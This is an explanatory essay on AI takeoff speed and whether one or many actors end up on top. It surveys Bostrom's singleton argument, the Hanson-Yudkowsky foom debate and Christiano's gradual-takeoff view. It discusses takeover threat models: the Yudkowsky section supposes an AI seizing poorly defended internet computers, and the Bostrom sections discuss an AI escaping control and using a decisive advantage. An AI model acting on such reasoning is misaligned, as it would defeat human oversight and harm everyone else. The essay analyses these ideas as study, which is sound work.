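# Takeoff speed and the expectation of one AI winner or many

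## What a singleton is and what takeoff speed measures

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how many actors will hold power once AI becomes very capable. Some expect one company, state or machine to take control of the world's future. Others expect many firms, governments and AI systems to coexist, with none able to dominate the rest.

Nick Bostrom (a philosopher who worked at Oxford), Eliezer Yudkowsky (an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Robin Hanson (an economist at George Mason University), and Paul Christiano (an AI safety researcher) all expect AI to transform the world. They disagree about how fast AI capability will grow and whether the growth will be concentrated in one project or spread across many. *Takeoff* is the usual name for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. People's expectations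 about takeoff tend to determine how many winners they expect, often before they consider politics or military power.

### One actor on top, or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He says this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. "Highest" here means highest among everyone within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

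Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that no one else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom writes that it could even be a moral code, with nobody in particular ruling. Suppose a code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, it is a singleton.

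"One winner" therefore describes only one kind of singleton, in which a particular lab, state or machine gets ahead of the rest and stays there. Bostrom thinks that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, and part of his case doesn't depend on AI. Separate states might create a singleton by agreement, for instance after a catastrophic war, so one could form even if no AI project can win a race.

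A singleton also need not feel like one to those living in it. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, so that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. Bostrom groups these arrangements together because all could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a divided world may be unable to solve.

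The alternative to a singleton is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several actors of comparable power remain and none can dominate the others. The number of people involved doesn't distinguish the two, since eight billion voters under one world republic form a singleton and two hostile governments make a multipolar world.

The leader of a technological race could take control of the world if it gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the competition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be harder than destroying it. An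 AI that could wipe out most of humanity but would not survive the attack has no decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. An actor can also have the advantage without using it, in which case no singleton has yet formed.

### Four properties under one name

Kokotajlo, a forecaster writing for the research group AI Impacts, notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. This is partly because "takeoff speed" refers to several properties that can vary separately. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes between how quickly capabilities improve, how smoothly they improve, and how concentrated power becomes. To assess whether there will be one winner or many, we need to separate four properties: duration, continuity, locality and the amount of change that weaker AI brings beforehand.

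**Duration** is the calendar time from the start of the takeoff to its end. Writers differ on when it starts. Bostrom measures from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject. The researcher Tom Davidson starts much earlier, when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post, describes his forecast that AI will take about three years to go from that point to being able to do all human jobs, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. His takeoff therefore lasts up to about four years, but it would last a year or less if measured from when AI can do every human job.

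A long takeoff can still happen within one project. For example, a secret laboratory could spend thirty years making small, steady improvements to a human-level machine without any outsider learning how those improvements work.

**Continuity** describes whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps. A capability that doubled every day for a month would rise smoothly and end about a billion times higher. A program that made no progress for ten years, leapt overnight, and then stalled for another ten would be discontinuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

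Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on what one plots. In a transcript of his responses to an essay by Christiano, Yudkowsky uses the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says that the almost critical pile that preceded it was the same pile an hour earlier. He grants that some step in any process is continuous on some level, but denies that the effects on the world must therefore be continuous too. Anyone who claims that AI progress will be smooth has to specify whether they mean the design of the systems, their test scores or their consequences.

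Growth is **local** if the gains stay inside one project and do not spread to its rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate that was largely about locality. Hanson opens with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements and uses them in its own work until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson then lists conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the others. The gap widens if earlier wins bring more resources, or if the first to arrive can grab something valuable and defend it easily. It narrows if competitors depend on each other for inputs or can copy the leader. Such copying is called *leakage*, whether it happens through publication, hiring, sale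 or theft.

A takeoff can be very short without being local. If thirty laboratories published every result each evening and advanced together from human-level AI to superintelligence in a month, nobody would have time to react, but no laboratory would get ahead. *Foom*, the word that Yudkowsky and Hanson use, covers only a takeoff that is both fast and local. Yudkowsky treats speed and locality separately. His 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff* argues that an AI rewriting its own methods should either stall quickly or improve very rapidly, since a steady pace on a human time scale would need diminishing returns of exactly the right size. He leaves locality to another post.

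The last property is **prior change**, meaning how much weaker AI transforms the world before the overwhelming kind exists. It can be small even when AI develops slowly. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by other things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI part starts at one millionth the size of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest doesn't grow. After four years the AI part is a hundredth the size of the rest, after five years a tenth, and after six the same size. Total output barely changes for most of that time, even though AI grows at the same rate throughout.

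### One three-year takeoff, several labels

The published scales measure different combinations of these properties. On Bostrom's scale, as Kokotajlo reports it, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Yudkowsky has used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the discussion site where much of this debate took place, uses "hard takeoff" for an expansion that takes minutes, days or months and is also abrupt and local. Christiano's definition depends on whether world output completes a slower doubling before a much faster one, not on how long the takeoff lasts.

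Now imagine that AI takes three years to go from human level to superintelligence.

| Scale | What it measures | Label for the three-year case |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Calendar time | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky | Calendar time | Not fast |
| LessWrong | Calendar time, abruptness and locality together | Not hard |
| CeSIA | Calendar time (slow means months or years) | Slow |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | Slow if weaker AI had already swollen the economy, fast if it had not |

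Two people can thus agree on every date in a forecast but disagree about whether the takeoff is slow, or both call it slow and mean different things. Davidson objects to calling his own three-year forecast "slow", and *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as gradual, continuous, fast and terrifying.

Christiano's distinction between fast and gradual takeoff is more useful than a number of days for asking whether there will be one winner or many, because it describes the technology a leading project's rivals would have. In a *fast takeoff*, AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful before weaker AI has transformed the world, so the leader's rivals have more or less ordinary technology. In a *gradual takeoff*, slightly weaker systems transform the world first, and the leader's rivals have those systems. Christiano calls gradual takeoff "slow", though he thinks it may last only a few years.

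Definitions that bundle the properties together can make arguments about the number of winners circular. The LessWrong definition of "hard takeoff" already includes one project keeping the gains, so it can't be used to show that a hard takeoff would produce one winner.

### From fast growth to one winner

The argument for a single winner is that AI capability will grow fast and the gains will stay within one project, so that project will get a decisive lead and end up in control. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano describes the fast-takeoff scenario as one in which whoever builds AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) has a decisive strategic advantage.

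The size of a leader's advantage depends on both the speed and the locality of takeoff. A *lead* is the distance between the first project and the second, measured in calendar time, in steps of progress or as a ratio of capability. If both projects follow the same exponential path, with capability doubling every *D* months, and the second is *L* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times its rival's. With a six-month gap and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the same gap gives a ratio of 64. But if the rival can copy each advance within a month, the gap shrinks to one month and the ratio falls to 2. If growth itself keeps accelerating, a fixed gap in months produces an ever larger ratio. This arithmetic doesn't establish how large a ratio would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on what the rivals could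 do with their weaker systems, alone or in alliance.

The argument has three links:

- **Growth:** AI capability will rise fast, and one project will keep most of the gains to itself.
- **Advantage:** gains of that kind will give the project a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals can catch up or combine against it.
- **Control:** the project, or whoever controls it by then, will use the advantage to become a singleton, and will neither hold back nor share power with the others.

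Hanson and Christiano both object to the growth link. Hanson doubts that one project could keep the gains, and Christiano doubts that AI could become overwhelming before weaker versions had changed the world. A third view is that takeoff will be gradual, as Christiano expects, but that one project might still reach a decisive advantage.

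## Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom has given two arguments for expecting a singleton. The first is based on the direction of human history and would hold even if AI never took off. The second is that one project could get far enough ahead in AI to take control of the world, and its chance of doing so depends on how fast its machines improve.

### The long trend towards larger governments

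In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom calls the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton the "singleton hypothesis", and considers it "more likely true than not". His historical evidence is the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with regional alliances and international institutions added since. If the trend continues to its end, one agency will stand above all the others.

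Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could help a singleton form, because they would make it easier for a central authority to find and stop challengers. They might also let a singleton last forever. If only a single agency can prevent arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonise space, support for creating one may spread as people see those dangers more clearly. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

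Bostrom also lists forces that work against a singleton. Cryptography could make central control harder as more of life moves online, and people who think a singleton's disadvantages or risks are too great may organise against it. The trend also has exceptions. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires and federations broke up, and it has never been able to tax or disarm its strongest members. Because the hypothesis includes the word "eventually", the world could stay divided for centuries after advanced AI arrives without refuting it. The argument also gives no reason to think the winner would be an AI project.

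The same note briefly describes the other route, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI, or in building things atom by atom, could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom developed this argument at length nine years later.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, starts the clock when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in general intellectual ability. He stops it when the machine vastly exceeds the combined ability of all humanity. To estimate the time in between, he writes the machine's rate of improvement as a fraction:

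Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to being improved. When recalcitrance is constant, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, so if a laboratory doubles its effort and progress continues at the old pace, recalcitrance has doubled.

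The effort comes from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world (through better chips or published research, for example), and from the AI itself. At first the AI contributes little. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which it contributes more than all other sources combined. After the crossover, each gain in the AI's ability adds to the effort going into the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI uses all its ability to improve itself, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, where *I* is intelligence and *k* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially.

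Bostrom also considers a case with faster growth. Suppose outside effort is constant and the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability, which at first doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, when the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, total effort has doubled. The next doubling of capability takes only 7.5 months, and 17.9 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, so something, such as the physical limits of computing, would have to slow growth before then.

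These numbers follow from an assumption about recalcitrance, and Bostrom offers several reasons why it might be low around the human level. Programmers might lack only one key insight, and finding it could take the AI from below human ability to far above it. There might also be an *overhang*, a stock of resources that a newly capable system could use at once. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project might also buy thousands of times more computing power once its system was shown to work. Meanwhile optimization power would rise, first because researchers and money would flow to a promising project and later because the AI would work on improving itself. Bostrom doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, but he concludes that a fast or moderate one is more likely.

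This is among the most disputed parts of the book. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a summary that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group, found the case weak because overhangs are one-off gains that developers had probably exhausted already, so the argument depends on a huge rise in optimization power. The objection has become stronger since 2014 for gains from reading, because today's language models learn from much of the public internet during their initial training, and their successors can't get a sudden boost by reading it for the first time. Grace said there that she did not think the argument for a relatively fast takeoff held.

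*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the book's biggest problem is its thin account of intelligence. Nobody can calculate with the fraction without a unit for intelligence, and Bostrom himself calls it "merely qualitative" until someone supplies one. His 18-month example therefore shows how feedback could shorten a takeoff, but we can't use it to estimate how long a real one would last.

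### Takeoff time against the gap between projects

Bostrom infers the number of winners by comparing the length of the takeoff with the first project's lead time over the second. If the takeoff is shorter than that lead, the first project completes its takeoff before any other project begins one.

Bostrom thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff, lasting weeks at most, at the same time. In a slow takeoff, lasting many years or decades, several projects would very probably develop side by side, with none of them far enough ahead to dominate. A moderate takeoff could easily have either outcome.

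For the size of the gap he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
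| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fits the first Soviet two-stage weapon, tested in November 1955, better than the 1953 date that Bostrom lists.)

In all six of Bostrom's cases, the gap between the leader and the next competitor is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom describes the typical lag as a few months to a few years, but three of the gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. A one-year takeoff would fit only within the three long gaps.

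All six races were between the same two superpowers and over large hardware, so they are also a narrow basis for predicting a race in software. Bostrom says mathematical inventions may be a closer match for AI. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its central methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

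Followers often benefited from espionage and published information, and sometimes just from learning that a project was feasible. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further, though probably not to nothing. Some projects will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has chosen an inferior method may need many months to switch even if it can watch the leader closely. More competitors would also narrow the expected gap between first and second, but only slowly, and he doubts there would be many, since the work may be less like designing T-shirts, which thousands of people do, than like developing the next generation of graphics chips, which only a few firms in the world can do.

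He adds that copying may get harder as the gap widens. A laboratory that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI running its own project might also leak less information than a human organisation, since it would have no unhappy employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

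A moderate takeoff could produce one winner, even if two projects' takeoffs overlapped, if most of the growth came at the end. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and a leader that starts six months ahead of its rival. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12. The rival doesn't reach even the crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months in which to disable it.

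### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability grows at a steady exponential rate and doubles every *D* months, the formula given earlier implies that a project with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. "Capability" here has to mean something countable, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. With a lead of three months, the ratio is 1.19 if capability doubles every 12 months, 1.7 if it doubles every 4 months, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week.

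This seems to show that faster growth favours a single winner. But it assumes that the follower stays three months behind however fast the field moves. A lead can also be fixed in steps of progress. At a 12-month doubling time, a three-month lead is a quarter of one doubling. While growth is steady, it makes no difference which description we use. When growth speeds up, they give very different results:

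| Doubling time | Ratio if the lead stays at three months | Ratio if the lead stays at a quarter of a doubling | Calendar time that a quarter of a doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.19 | 3 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 1.19 | 1 month |
| 1 week | about 8,000 | 1.19 | less than 2 days |

If the follower stays a fixed number of steps behind the leader, the ratio between their levels stays the same however fast growth becomes. Faster growth only shortens the delay between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it.

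A lead stays fixed in calendar time if each project improves by its own efforts and learns nothing from the other. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, including the point at which growth takes off. This happens in Bostrom's one-year example, where the rival still needs its full nine months to reach the crossover even though a more advanced system already exists elsewhere. A lead stays closer to fixed in steps if whatever speeds up progress reaches both projects at once, as cheaper chips, published methods or AI tools that anyone could buy would.

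In *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's discussion of chapter 5, Katja Grace (2014) applies this to the period before the crossover, when by definition most of a system's improvement comes from outside it. She infers that the rest of the world must be improving at a similar pace. If she is right, the leader can't count on a growing advantage until its AI produces most of its own improvement, and its lead at that point may be small.

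In chapter 11, Bostrom discusses a later race between projects that are already superintelligent. One might win decisively with a lead of only a few days, because such projects would do research thousands or millions of times faster than people. He accepts, though, that this effect disappears if the spread of technology speeds up as much as its development. In chapter 5, he treats copying as something that reduces the leader's advantage but doesn't ask whether it would speed up along with the takeoff. He says a rival may need many months to change methods, which is reasonable if people have to make the change. If the rival's own AI can rewrite the code and run the experiments, the delay could shrink along with the doubling time. Some delays, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, would still be hard to shorten.

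The ratio also compares the leader only with the second project, but a decisive strategic advantage requires enough power to dominate everyone. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a common objection to Bostrom's picture, that no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.

A commenter under Grace's post disputed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.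 He also thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% if its kind of AI research turned out to be far more valuable than anyone had thought. Without such a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

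### Whether the leader would take control

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it. Bostrom considers the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It may have had, or been able to gain, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, and Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann supported versions of this approach. The United States could also have traded its monopoly for a strong world government. In 1946 it tried something similar with the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

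Whether the United States had such an advantage is disputed. One commenter in the discussion that Grace led argued that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A participant in another discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented the Soviet bomb, but didn't use that advantage. He cited von Neumann's support for preventive war, which is evidence only of what one adviser believed. The case is awkward for the argument because either a 49-month lead in nuclear weapons was not decisive, or it was decisive and no singleton followed.

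Bostrom responds that the things that restrain people might not restrain a superintelligent AI:

- **Appetite for risk:** Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, because the second half of a fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would accept the bet if the odds were even slightly better.
- **Rules and roles:** People often settle for a result that is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. An AI need not have been built with such limits.
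- **Uncertainty:** Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, which makes people hesitate before an irreversible step. A superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.
- **Internal conflict:** If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later turn on the remaining 25, and so on. Every member has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI would not face this problem, although the people controlling it might.
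- **Cost:** A nuclear war of conquest would have been unthinkably destructive. A leader that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted.

The first four points apply mainly to an AI that acts for itself. If the AI does what a company or government tells it to, the human restraints remain, and only the lower cost clearly makes a takeover more likely. Grace made a related point about the nuclear case, writing that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group of the people involved would have found it hard to do so on their own. Bostrom's argument that an advantage leads to a singleton is therefore strongest for a machine that has its own goals and has escaped control, and weaker for a laboratory with a board, employees and a government above it.

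### If nobody wins the first race

Chapter 11 describes what would follow if several powers emerged from the takeoff instead of one. Machine workers could push human wages below what a person needs to live on, though people who owned capital might become very rich. Because software is easy to copy, the number of digital workers could grow until each earned only enough to keep running.

Bostrom thinks a world of this kind might not last. The first superintelligent systems might be *emulations*, working software copies of particular human brains, and these might then invent a much better kind of AI. That would start a second takeoff and give one power another chance to pull ahead. Digital workers could also make very large organisations easier to run. A government staffed by copies of one loyal mind would have few problems with office politics or disobedience, so it might keep growing past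 the size at which a human bureaucracy would become unmanageable.

The remaining route is a treaty. Rival powers could all gain by avoiding war and sharing out the resources of space, but each would need to know that the others were keeping their word. Bostrom suggests that they might jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce the agreement against any of them, and that agency would be a singleton. He sees no clear reason why the parties would take long to reach a deal if they were ever going to reach one. If they failed to agree, they might fight until one coalition won, or the conflict might never end.

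## Yudkowsky's case for fast gain inside one project

Yudkowsky and Hanson held their debate in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself very rapidly and the gains to stay with the project that built it. In Bostrom's argument, the number of winners depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far ahead the leader is. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a short takeoff, and separate reasons why rivals would fail to copy the leader.

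In the chapter *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed points on which he and Yudkowsky already agreed, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

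Yudkowsky credited the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a better one still. Yudkowsky did not claim to know how fast this would go. *The Weak Inside View* discusses Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips getting more powerful at a steady rate. The trend depends on human engineers, who think at human speed. Yudkowsky says progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he declines to say by how much.

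### How one improvement leads to the next

Yudkowsky describes several ways steady effort can lead to sudden gains. One is a *cascade*, in which one advance makes others of a different kind possible. Farming allowed regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. He thinks something similar happened in the evolution of the human brain. Selection pressure may have been no stronger than before, but each change made the next one easier to reach.

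In a *cycle*, the same process repeats, with its output fed back in as input. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .* gives the example of the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Yudkowsky later used the same example in replying to Christiano. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. With *k* at only 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let the pile run, a rise of about 16,000 times, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

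*Insight* is knowledge that makes a class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Natural selection involves little insight, because it works only through small variations on what already exists. Yudkowsky expects an AI's progress to jump when the AI gains enough insight to do AI theory itself.

The most important item on his list is *recursion*. People build bridges using knowledge of materials. They gained that knowledge through methods such as science, which they carry out with brains produced by natural selection. People have greatly improved their knowledge and methods, but their brain circuitry has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. An AI could also change the system it thinks with. Suppose its programmers ask it to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI then replaces its own memory system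 with the new one, it becomes better at solving the next problem, including how to improve itself again.

*Recursive Self-Improvement* compares self-improvement to a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially even though brains have stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expects faster-than-exponential growth once the mind also improves. He adds that nobody can describe a real self-improving AI by solving an equation like this.

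Self-improvement can also stop almost immediately. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can optimize itself too. Yudkowsky imagines one that becomes 20% faster on the first pass and uses the time it saves to find more improvements. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. For a first gain of *g*, where each round adds *k* times as much as the round before, the total gain is *g*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. The compiler's *k* is 0.2. If it were 0.9, the same first gain would lead to a total gain of 200%, and if it were 1 or more, there would be no limit until something else changed.

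The real examples available in 2008 all had a low *k*. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including its rules for making new rules. It became champion of a war game without having played a human before, but then it ran out of useful changes. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help them build better tools and never came close to taking over the world. In *. . . Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky replies that a mouse hardly makes anyone better at inventing things. He says the result might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many inventions have made further inventions easier.

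The examples of EURISKO and Engelbart fit Yudkowsky's theory, but they don't support his forecast. They show that a system can work on its own tools and still stall. His forecast depends on an AI with a *k* above 1, and he had no example of one.

### The human brain as a precedent

Yudkowsky's main evidence that such an AI is possible comes from human evolution. He says the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA. Yet humans can do things that chimpanzees can't do at all, and nothing suggests that this difference required a hundred times more computing power or a thousand times more genes.

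Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that, at least up to the human level, better brains did not become steadily harder to find, even for a process with no foresight. If so, there is no reason to expect an AI that can understand its own design to stall there either.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky considers whether general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He calls the evidence for this only a light suggestion. Humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate, so the difference in their intelligence may come from a long cascade of changes. The comparison may also tell us little about AI, which human programmers build by other means. It is better evidence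 that a modest change in design can produce a large jump in ability than that AI will make such a jump in days.

Extra hardware could make the jump faster. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. If it took over the poorly defended computers on the internet, it might have ten thousand times more computing power. Even if that only made it ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. Evolution was far slower, taking about five million years to make the brains of humans' ancestors five times as large. The internet example is dated, because leading AI developers now train their systems in some of the world's largest data centres, which leaves less unused computing power to seize. A discovery that made the same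 machines much more efficient could still have a similar effect.

### Why rivals would fail to copy it

The fast gains described so far could happen in a thousand AI systems at once, but in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects them to happen in one. His main reason is that AI systems with different designs can't easily exchange what they have learned. Two systems might both form a concept of an apple after first seeing one, but each would store the concept in its own internal language. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to pass on such knowledge directly. He points out that AI researchers in 2008 shared raw data, such as records of chess games, but almost never plugged one program's learned knowledge into another, because it was easier for a new program to learn everything again.

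He thinks improvements to code would be just as hard to trade, because a system can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with a different design. An AI that understood AI theory well enough could adapt such changes, but he expects the takeoff to have begun by the time an AI can do that. The early gains, and whatever they make possible, would therefore stay within the project that made them.

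Yudkowsky also doubts that many specialised AI systems would split the work, each matching humans at one kind of job. He compares such a system to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A program can beat people at chess by special methods, but he expects anything able to do biological research like a human would need most of what a mind needs for other jobs.

Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans bears on the objection that no project could produce more than the rest of the world combined. In *Hard Takeoff*, he says that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, even though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Similarly, a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equal to one scientist who has read everything they have read and can connect it all. If he is right, adding up the rival projects' researchers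 and budgets would overstate their ability to keep up. The comparison is weaker once the rivals have AI systems almost as good as the leader's.

A local takeoff need not happen within days. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that this would still be a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The outcome would then depend on secrecy as well as technology.

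### Three kinds of technological landscape

Yudkowsky states his premise about sharing most clearly in a comment under Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*. Hanson had argued that people can treat almost any important technology as a war only one side can win, and that if enough of them do, they stop sharing and trading and the war becomes real. He asked why AI should be different from other technologies that make some people rich and leave others behind.

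Yudkowsky answered that it depends on the "tech landscape", meaning how much advantage each further step of progress brings and how easily others can share it. He distinguished three cases.

| Landscape | If participants share their advances | If they do not share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | The leader makes only a small part of the total progress and cannot dominate the others | One participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates |
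| Upward cliffs, or progress that is naturally hard to share | One participant may still get the option of taking over | One participant may get the option of taking over |

In a smooth landscape, secrecy doesn't give anyone enough of an advantage to take control. In a somewhat steep one, a small advantage helps its owner gain a larger one, so a participant who keeps everything private can eventually outgrow the rest. Sharing prevents this, because everyone then builds on the same discoveries. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's self-fulfilling war can happen only in the somewhat steep landscape.

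In a landscape with cliffs, the participants might trade all their discoveries up to time *T*, and then one of them might make a discovery at *T* + 1 that is enough to take over the world. That participant would have to choose whether to use it. A participant might also leave the trading agreement early. It could keep reading what the others publish while building private advantages, or it could rely entirely on its own research. Either way, the others' willingness to share would not protect them.

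Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, probably belonged in the somewhat steep landscape. He placed AI in the one with cliffs or progress that is hard to share, because he thought AI could improve itself and that knowledge would be difficult to trade between AI systems. If AI belonged in the somewhat steep landscape instead, publication, trade and treaties could prevent a single winner, and Yudkowsky's conclusion would hold only if people chose not to use them. Hanson replied that a claim this unusual needed a very good additional argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

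The last landscape also combines two conditions that call for different evidence. If rivals regularly match a leader's advances within months, progress is not naturally hard to share. But a cliff could still lie further ahead, and measuring how quickly rivals have caught up so far would not reveal it.

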